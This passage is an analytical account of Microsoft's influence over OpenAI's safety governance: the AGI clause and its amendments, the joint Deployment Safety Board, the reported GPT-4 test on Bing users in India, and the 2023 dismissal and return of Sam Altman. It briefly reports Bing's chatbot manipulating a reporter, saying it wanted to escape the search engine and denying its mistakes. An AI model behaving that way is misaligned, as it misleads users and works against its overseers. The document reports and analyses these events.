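The 2019 deal also contained a term meant to protect OpenAI's mission from its investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose access to future models. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could make that declaration, according to Fortune (2025).

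OpenAI also said it could refuse to license earlier technology. Fortune (2019) reported that its co-founder Greg Brockman told the press OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license it, and would not if a licence went against the mission. Microsoft's rights grew when the companies amended the contract in 2021 and 2023, and the published summaries don't show how much freedom to refuse OpenAI kept.

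Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI clause in 2019. The clause became a more serious threat as Microsoft built products on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified at trial that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and that he wanted to secure access to the results, GeekWire reported. By 2025, Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely to escape the contract.

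The clause gave Microsoft one reason to favour speed, because it had to earn what it could before OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. It also gave Microsoft a reason to resist that declaration, but not to want caution, since Microsoft would have done best if the models kept improving and nobody called them AGI. The clause could also have discouraged OpenAI's directors from being frank about risk. If they had come to think a system was powerful enough to need special handling, formally declaring it AGI would have started a dispute with the company's largest investor.

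The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies' 2023 agreement also changed the definition of AGI, tying it to profit. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Under that test, a system could be extremely dangerous without counting as AGI, and Microsoft would lose its access only once OpenAI could pay it in full. This would have given Microsoft another reason to want fast commercial growth and little reason to want caution.

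An AGI declaration might not have cut Microsoft off. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would receive everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Holmes and colleagues say only a declaration could end Microsoft's access before then. Both versions come from the same news outlet, and the contract is not public.

OpenAI had also presented the limit on investors' returns as a safety measure, saying it reduced the temptation to deploy something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". According to the judge's summary, Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on the $2 billion it added in 2021, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it agreed to add in 2023. These limits add up to the $92 billion in Brad Smith's memo to the board.

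A cap can encourage caution because an investor close to it gains little from taking more risk, but these caps were too high to have much of that effect. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from cloud sales, which had no cap.

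### How Microsoft renegotiated the clause in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. OpenAI needed the approval quickly because a SoftBank-led funding round depended on finishing the conversion by the end of the year. In June The Decoder relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft was withholding its approval to get the AGI clause removed.

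The evidence for Microsoft's motive comes from that report, but the court documents confirm that Microsoft could delay the conversion. The October agreement then removed much of the clause's force. This affected a safety promise more concretely than anything the merger veto is known to have done. Microsoft's general right to approve changes in structure let it reopen a specific protection six years later, when OpenAI badly needed its consent.

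The next table lists the main changes and what each gave Microsoft a reason to favour. The terms come from OpenAI's announcement, except the end of the profit cap, which GeekWire reported.

| Term from October 2025 | Caution, speed or neither |
|---|---|
| An independent expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI | Neither. It protects Microsoft from a premature declaration. |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products last through 2032, including after AGI | Speed, mildly. Models that arrive after 2032 may fall outside the licence. |
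| Its rights to confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that is sooner | Speed in research, and a late verdict from the panel. |
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until the panel verifies AGI | Speed in sales, and a late verdict from the panel. |
| Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies | Speed. It can now join the race itself. |
| If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration, limits on computing power apply | Caution in form. The limits are far above what leading models used at the time. |
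| Microsoft's returns have no cap | Both. It gains more from growth and loses more if an accident ruins OpenAI. |

OpenAI's list of changes mentions safety only once. It says Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails", but OpenAI did not explain what these are or who decides whether they are adequate. The guardrails would give Microsoft a reason to take care if they let OpenAI withhold a model until Microsoft had protected it properly, but they would add little if they only required Microsoft to follow its usual procedures.

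The panel is similarly hard to judge. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* says that the companies had not named its members, published its criteria or agreed on a definition. An outside panel could be fairer than a board that stands to gain from a declaration. But the panel's published task is to decide whether a system counts as AGI, and it may have no say over whether the system is safe to release.

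Regulators obtained a more direct protection. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new company's board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides on safety and security issues. Microsoft's potential losses therefore should not count in those decisions. The rule does not bind Microsoft, which can still argue for an early launch on business grounds. It will work only if the directors recognise when a business decision is also a safety decision.

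### The 2026 amendment

OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. The companies then amended the contract again. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but other companies can now obtain licences too. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit that The Information put at $38 billion.

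Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is reasonable for the revenue share, which no longer depends on a verdict about AGI. But the announcement does not mention Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which under the 2025 terms end early if the panel verifies AGI. Unless the companies changed that term privately, Microsoft may still lose those rights if AGI is declared before 2030.

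Otherwise, Microsoft now has much less reason to care whether anyone declares AGI. Its interest in how fast OpenAI releases models depends partly on whether OpenAI's payments to it reach their $38 billion limit before 2030. If Microsoft's share of sales were 20 percent, for example, OpenAI would reach the limit after $190 billion of sales. If OpenAI expected to get there well before 2030, delaying a model by a few months would postpone some payments to Microsoft without reducing the total. If OpenAI expected to fall short, any lost sales would reduce Microsoft's total, giving Microsoft a reason to oppose the delay.

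The end of exclusivity slightly weakens Microsoft's interest in speed, because competing clouds can sell the same models and Microsoft gains less from each launch. Microsoft still gets a head start, since OpenAI must normally release its products first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

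## The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board and the Bing test in India

Microsoft also helped decide whether OpenAI's models were safe to release. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before public release. In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft denied this in 2024 but has since reportedly admitted testing GPT-4 there.

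### How the review was supposed to work

Microsoft (2023) described the board in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. Microsoft and OpenAI had together set capability thresholds. A model that reached one of these levels of ability had to go to the board for review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means building a model into another product, such as Bing.

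Staff at both companies wrote documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They brought in outside evaluators where they thought it appropriate. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, because filters and other safeguards can change how a model behaves. By October 2023 the joint board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

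Microsoft's description of the board leaves out its members, its voting rule and the thresholds. It also doesn't say whether the board could stop a release, or what would happen if one company went ahead without the board. The paper names a different body for "tough calls" inside Microsoft, the Responsible AI Council, which Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, led together.

People who dealt with the board spoke of its approval as required, so both companies seem to have expected to wait for it. There is no public evidence that either company could force the other to wait.

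### The test in India

Microsoft had been working on a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, long before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, so by that autumn Microsoft had a much stronger model to test.

On 23 November 2022, a user complained about the Bing chatbot on Microsoft's support forum, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Futurism's *Beta Busted* noted that testers' complaints from that month resembled those from American users after the chatbot's launch the following February. The complaints alone don't show which model produced the answers, since a weaker model could have given equally rude ones.

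Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. He said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

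Much of this was second-hand, as Kokotajlo made clear. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his colleagues were right about the model.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The reference to a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's paper of the previous autumn, which dated the joint board's processes to 2021, included GPT-4 among the models they had covered and mentioned no earlier board. The companies may simply have renamed or reorganised the board.

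Microsoft later changed its account, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Madhyamam, the Indian news site that published the article, reports that after Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation came out in April 2026, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. A single news site is weak evidence for such an important reversal, and it may be wrong about the timing.

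But there is sworn evidence for the test itself. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). Musk's lawyers called her, and she had left after OpenAI dissolved her team, so she was hardly a neutral witness. Even so, Kokotajlo also said that GPT-4 was in the test, and Microsoft reportedly admitted it.

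Microsoft's 2024 denial was therefore probably false, though Shaw may not have known that. A spokesman relies on what product teams tell him, and this was a limited test from 18 months earlier. The 2023 statement about "earlier models" may have been accurate, since the first tests did predate GPT-4, but it gave readers the wrong impression if a later test had used the new model.

### Who told OpenAI's directors

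OpenAI's directors had a duty to oversee its safety, and Microsoft's test was plainly relevant to that duty. According to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test when an employee took her aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

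How much Altman knew is less clear. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but also that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff who worked with Microsoft and did not tell their superiors. If Altman knew by the time of the meeting, he was withholding safety-relevant information from his directors; otherwise, the failure was in how OpenAI communicated the breach internally. Windows Central, summarising an earlier press report, likewise says that Altman attended the meeting but did not mention the test, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

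None of these accounts describes Microsoft telling the directors either. It may have had no duty to do so, because the companies were supposed to communicate through the joint board. That could work only if Microsoft went to the joint board before the test and someone on the joint board then told OpenAI's directors. The directors instead learned of the test from a question an employee asked in passing.

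There are no reports that the test caused serious harm. Mowshowitz argues that it had a lasting effect because it put the idea of Sydney into the text on which developers later trained other models. This seems a weak charge against the India test, since the February 2023 launch produced far more writing about Sydney. The better reason to care is that Microsoft had agreed on a safety procedure with OpenAI and apparently ignored it the first time it mattered commercially.

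### Bing's launch in February 2023

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. According to Microsoft, its testers and OpenAI's had tried before the launch to make the underlying model misbehave, and a mixed team of experts had then done the same to the finished chatbot. Other testers used it as ordinary people would. Another Microsoft paper (2023), on the new Bing's safeguards, explains that the chatbot based its answers on high-ranking web pages and linked to them.

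These preparations missed a serious problem with long conversations. The chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape the search engine. It told him it loved him and insisted that he was not happily married, as Fortune (2023) recounted. A GeekWire reporter found that it could do impressive research but also made basic mistakes and denied them.

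Microsoft first responded with a blog post that treated some of the odd behaviour as a lesson in how people used the product. It then limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. This crude but quick fix dealt with the cause Microsoft had identified, because shorter conversations gave the model less opportunity to drift into the behaviour that had alarmed Roose.

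Microsoft continued the launch, bringing the chatbot to its phone apps on 22 February, less than a week after the main fixes, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023). According to Fortune (2023), the company confirmed in mid-March that Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, and it almost eliminated the waiting list. Until then, most users had not known they were trying out OpenAI's unreleased model.

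The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot on an unfinished GPT-4. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* says the concern was about inconsistencies in the model. If the report is right, the developer was urging caution on its partner, though people usually hope for the opposite. OpenAI still supplied the model despite its warning.

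The February launch failed differently from the India test. According to Shaw, a joint body had approved the use of GPT-4 this time, but the model still misbehaved within days. Testers in India had already complained of similar behaviour, so whoever approved the launch either had not seen those complaints or did not consider them a reason to wait. A company can follow a review procedure exactly and still release a faulty product if the reviewers never see the evidence from earlier tests.

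Microsoft's conduct fits the prediction that a partner acts when a problem reaches its own products and customers. The complaints from India posted on a support forum led to no known restriction, while those that reached the front page of the New York Times led to limits within days. Microsoft's response also fits the prediction that partners try extra filters and limits before they suspend a model. However, embarrassing conversations were a fairly mild danger, and Microsoft might have withdrawn the chatbot over a worse one.

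### Disputed approvals for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman, the chief executive, told the directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy researcher, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The report suggests that the joint board didn't approve everything put before it, or at least not at once, and that the directors couldn't rely on Altman to tell them the result.

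In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had made the directors' work difficult for years by withholding information and sometimes "outright lying" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She had voted to dismiss Altman, so she had a reputation to defend, but if her account of the GPT-4 approvals were wrong, OpenAI could produce the documents to show it.

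The next dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that Murati had asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

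Her testimony is stronger evidence than most of what is known about the board, because she spoke under oath about conversations she took part in. It doesn't establish whether Altman lied or misunderstood his lawyers, or that GPT-4 Turbo reached users without a review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that it did, according to the Piedmont Exedra, but a lawyer's contention is not evidence. The jury didn't have to decide, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

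Some reports confuse this episode with the Bing test. According to a Business Insider article that Sarkariforms reposted, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". The India test took place about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, so the article probably merges two incidents.

Molo put his version of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described even if the model turned out to be safe. His reasoning holds regardless of who paid him, because a director who learns that a chief executive invented an exemption can no longer trust later reports that a model has passed its review. The directors had few other ways to check.

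These accounts mention no objection from Microsoft. It shared the board with OpenAI and was going to sell the models, so it was entitled to ask for the missing approvals, and it may have done so privately. But if Microsoft had treated the board as a serious protection, an attempt to bypass it should have troubled Microsoft at least as much as it troubled Murati.

### What OpenAI would not tell Microsoft about o1

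By 2024 Microsoft was the one complaining that it lacked information. That September, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The Information reported in March 2025 that Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, had confronted OpenAI staff on a video call in autumn 2024. He wanted documentation of how OpenAI had made o1 reason, and complained that OpenAI was not keeping its side of the companies' agreement.

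The complaint seems to have been mainly commercial. Suleyman's division was training its own models, and OpenAI's methods would have helped it catch up. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep them secret. It also hid o1's full reasoning from ordinary users, partly to protect its lead over competitors.

The missing information could still matter for safety. A company that hosts a reasoning model would want to know whether the reasoning it can see reflects how the model reaches its answers, and whether OpenAI's training might have taught the model to hide something. Without knowing the training methods, Microsoft could test o1's behavior but would find it harder to predict how it might behave in untested situations. No public account shows that Microsoft's safety reviewers asked for these documents or that OpenAI refused them.

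Microsoft offered the early version of o1 on Azure from the month of its release, so it did not treat whatever information it lacked as a reason to stop selling the model. The episode also qualifies the FTC staff's finding that cloud providers had contractual rights to see how developers built and tested their models. Those rights are less useful when the developer decides what counts as a full answer and the partner keeps selling the model in the meantime.

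### What became of the board

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still reviews OpenAI's models. Toner testified in 2026 that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash", according to Techyes' *Making AI models is “more like alchemy than chemistry,” Toner says*, a copy of The Verge's live coverage of the trial. When OpenAI listed the changes to its agreement with Microsoft in October 2025, it did not include any change to the safety board. The companies may have kept the safety board under unpublished terms, or let it lapse as they began to compete.

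OpenAI also formed its own safety and security committee in May 2024. That September, it said the committee, made up of OpenAI directors, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. This is a clearer power than any Microsoft described for the joint board, but the committee answers only to OpenAI, and Microsoft has no vote on it.

Microsoft's strongest check now is probably its review of its own products. In the 2023 paper, Microsoft said it tested each model again inside the product that used it, and that an expert team independent of the product groups would attack every generative AI product Microsoft considered high-risk. It also ran content filters on the OpenAI models it sold through Azure. Microsoft needs nobody's permission for these checks, which can make Copilot or Azure safer, but they don't cover the same model in ChatGPT or on any other company's cloud,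 where OpenAI can now run its products.

In February 2025 Microsoft added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which it tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Microsoft wrote the framework mainly for its own models, and it is less clear what the company would do about a model that OpenAI had built, tested and declared safe. Refusing such a model would mean telling customers that OpenAI's judgment was wrong.

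### Joint review when both companies want to ship

A second reviewer helps only if it sometimes objects when the first would not. Suppose, hypothetically, that each company would object to half of all dangerous releases, independently of the other. Both would approve a quarter of them, so together they would stop 75 percent. If the same deadline and hope of profit influenced both companies, they would tend to approve the same releases, and the figure could fall towards 50 percent.

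Skipping the review does as much damage. If the two companies judged independently but one launch in three bypassed the board, they would stop two thirds of 75 percent, which is again 50 percent, the same as a single company that always held its own review.

In late 2022 the two companies had strong reasons to agree. Microsoft wanted to challenge Google in search before Google had a chatbot. OpenAI wanted up to $10 billion from Microsoft, and the companies announced a new investment in January 2023. A quarrel about a small test in India would have strained the relationship when OpenAI had an unusual amount to lose. No document shows that the money kept OpenAI quiet, but on the incentives alone one would expect OpenAI to stay silent.

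The review may also have been skipped innocently, because Microsoft's engineers thought of the India test as an experiment and not a release. The 2023 wording required a review before a model's first release, and a test on members of the public looks like one, but the 2022 rules may have been vaguer. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo could likewise have been about whether an improved version of an approved model counted as a new one. People in a hurry usually settle such questions in favour of going ahead. The companies could have avoided both disputes by requiring a review whenever anyone outside the two firms would use a model the board had not seen, and by letting somebody with no stake in the launch decide on exemptions.

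Outsiders probably hear mostly about the board's failures, because lawsuits and leaks reveal the reviews that went wrong. Kokotajlo said only that OpenAI's safety procedures "rarely" seemed to slow anything down, and the two additions to GPT-4 that lacked approval suggest that the board sometimes withheld it. The rule that Microsoft had to wait for approval also gave employees a standard to appeal to. Without it, the employee who stopped McCauley after the meeting would have had no breach to report.

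## Microsoft and other investors when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. Four of the six voted for it: Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In their public statement, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that he would return. Of the four who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

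Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no board seat or vote. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, so they were entitled to ignore investors' wishes. They still agreed to reinstate Altman within five days, and evidence from Musk's lawsuit details what Microsoft did in that time.

### Why the directors acted

Sutskever had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He said in his deposition that the other directors asked him to collect screenshots to support what he had told them (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). In his report, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, the Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied some of the material.

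McCauley and Toner said the board could not rely on being told about important decisions. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that OpenAI could make a major release such as ChatGPT without the directors knowing. Toner was less surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", but she thought it proved that OpenAI's procedures were inadequate. GeekWire also reports Altman's answer that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. The directors also objected to Microsoft's test in India.

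In an essay for The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They did not say he had been about to release a particular dangerous model.

The directors had prepared for the vote but not for its aftermath. Toner testified that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at either man's personnel file, or taken advice from Microsoft or any other investor, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. They told Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, only the night before. Toner has said they kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had known. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy before the vote, but it doesn't explain why the directors said so little afterwards, when hundreds of employees and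 a very large investor were asking what Altman had done.

### What Microsoft did

Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was dismissed. Nadella testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", and that a director should have contacted him as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). By that night Brockman, OpenAI's president, had resigned, along with its head of research and several other researchers. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

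Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday that he had "one idea". By the evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stands for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, mostly to match their pay and the shares they stood to lose. This was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

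On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. He told the court that he had feared they would start a new company or go to Google or Musk's xAI. In his deposition he called the plan "definitely not my preferred thing", because he would rather OpenAI had stayed intact.

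On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and brought Altman back. They told the directors that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed the letter, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever also signed it. He testified that he had changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company, and he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary".

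Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". He said he never got a clear explanation and suspected jealousy or poor communication. The directors may well have explained themselves badly, but Nadella's testimony implies that Microsoft began preparing a place for Altman within about a day, without knowing whether the accusations against him were true.

### Computing power and the other investors

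Microsoft's most obvious leverage over OpenAI was its control of the company's computing. Forbes reported that weekend that some investors hoped to force the board to back down through a staff revolt, a lawsuit and a refusal by Microsoft to hand over cloud credits. Semafor reported that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft promised in January, and that much of it was to come as computing. Microsoft could have done serious damage just by delivering the rest slowly. No evidence has emerged that it threatened to do so, and Nadella said publicly that he remained committed to the partnership.

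Computing power mattered more as a way to attract researchers. People who train very large models cannot easily continue their work elsewhere, because few employers have the machines. Microsoft had them, and it also held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella made this point in a podcast interview during the crisis, saying of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer read this to the court as evidence of control. Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, which would not disappear if OpenAI collapsed.

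Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, affected the employees' finances more directly. It was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees who had expected to sell shares within weeks now held stock in a company that might not survive the month. This would have mattered even without a threat from Thrive, since any buyer would have hesitated. The sale went ahead early in 2024, after Altman's return.

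Press reports named Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global among the investors who wanted Altman back. Reuters reported on 20 November that some investors were considering suing the directors. Such a lawsuit would have been hard to win, because OpenAI had warned investors in writing that its mission came before their profits. The reports relied mostly on unnamed sources. Much less has come out about these firms than about Microsoft, whose executives' messages and testimony became evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

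### The choice of new directors

On Tuesday, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask which new directors they would accept. The court released the messages in January 2026 with many of the names blacked out. Most of the names became public when Nadella testified in May, and GeekWire published them. Altman and the Microsoft executives discussed 14 people, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The table shows six of the names.

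| Candidate | Microsoft's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Scott wrote "strong strong no"; Nadella objected to her ties to a competitor | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, venture investor and former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected to his ties to Amazon | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Scott called her "great" | Did not join |
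| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky" | Joined in November 2023 |
| Bret Taylor, technology executive | No objection in the published messages | Joined in November 2023 as chair |

Microsoft had more success blocking candidates for OpenAI's board than placing them. Neither of the people Nadella opposed joined, and only one of those his team favoured did, four months later. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts, but Altman first asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it", and Nadella wanted to telephone Summers that night.

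Nadella testified that Altman's side had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor added that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors (Luciano-Adams, 2026, in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Both statements are probably true, but they understate Microsoft's influence. Altman was negotiating his return with directors who were about to leave, and his bargaining position depended on Microsoft's offer, so he had little reason to propose a director Microsoft had firmly rejected.

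Nadella's stated objections to Greene and Gordon were commercial, and none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked him why, he said he "didn't think the challenge was safety" and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from collapsing. The new board therefore started with less knowledge of AI safety than the old one. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who now chairs its safety committee, partly filled that gap when he joined in 2024.

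### The observer seat

In late November 2023, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) cited reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. OpenAI then announced that Microsoft would get an observer, who could attend meetings and see confidential papers but not vote. Microsoft had pushed for this after the dismissal, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). An observer would at least have learned of the plan to dismiss Altman before the vote, if the directors had discussed it in a formal meeting.

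Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, writing that it had seen "significant progress" and no longer needed the role. Concern about competition regulators was probably another reason, because a board role makes an investment look more like control. Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024) reported that Apple dropped its plan for an observer at the same time. Britain's competition authority had begun examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI partly because of Microsoft's role in Altman's return. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

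Microsoft lost little by leaving its board role. Its 2023 agreement already let it place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, and its approval rights over major decisions did not depend on that role. It had also just learned how much influence it could have without a board seat.

### Was this an attack on safety oversight?

On one reading, investors overrode a board that was using its power to put safety first. Sutskever complained in his report about the conditions for developing safe AGI, and Toner and McCauley both said that Altman had weakened safety oversight. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board the power to remove the chief executive so that investors' interests would not decide such matters. When the board used that power, Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to the chief executive and his staff.

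On the other reading, the investors rescued a company from directors who had thrown it into chaos without explaining why. Shear, whom those directors had appointed, wrote at the time that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings carry less weight than independent ones would, because the new directors commissioned the investigation and never published the full report.

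Safety and candour are also harder to separate than WilmerHale's summary suggests. The directors relied on Altman's reports to oversee safety, so dismissing him over his candour was partly about safety, though they never explained this in enough detail for employees or Microsoft to check.

In their letter threatening to leave, OpenAI's employees said the directors had told the company's leaders that letting it be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position can make sense for a charity whose purpose is to make AI safe rather than to keep a company alive, but only if the company's collapse would slow dangerous work or move it to more careful developers. Microsoft's offer meant that a collapse would probably do neither, because the same researchers would carry on under Altman inside Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the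 calculus for us about the best way to pursue" the mission, presumably for this reason.

The directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as a possible chief executive of OpenAI. Toner thought this was "an option worth considering". Microsoft could have blocked a merger if its approval rights from 2019 still covered mergers. Nobody has said that the discussions got far enough for the board to ask Microsoft.

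The evidence supports neither reading completely. The investors helped defeat the only body that could remove Altman, without finding out whether its complaints were justified, but they did not force through a model that the directors were trying to stop. Microsoft was shielding OpenAI's chief executive from his own board, mainly to protect its own access to OpenAI's staff and technology. This only modestly supports the prediction that a partner dependent on one developer will put such access ahead of the developer's safety procedures, because the case was already famous and anyone making the prediction would have had it in mind.

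### Employees or investors

The order of events suggests that the employees were the main cause of Altman's return. According to Scott's email, they threatened to resign before Microsoft had set up the subsidiary or announced its offer. The investors had no votes and a weak legal case. If the staff had accepted Murati or Shear, Nadella would have had little choice but to work with the new chief executive, as he said he was willing to do.

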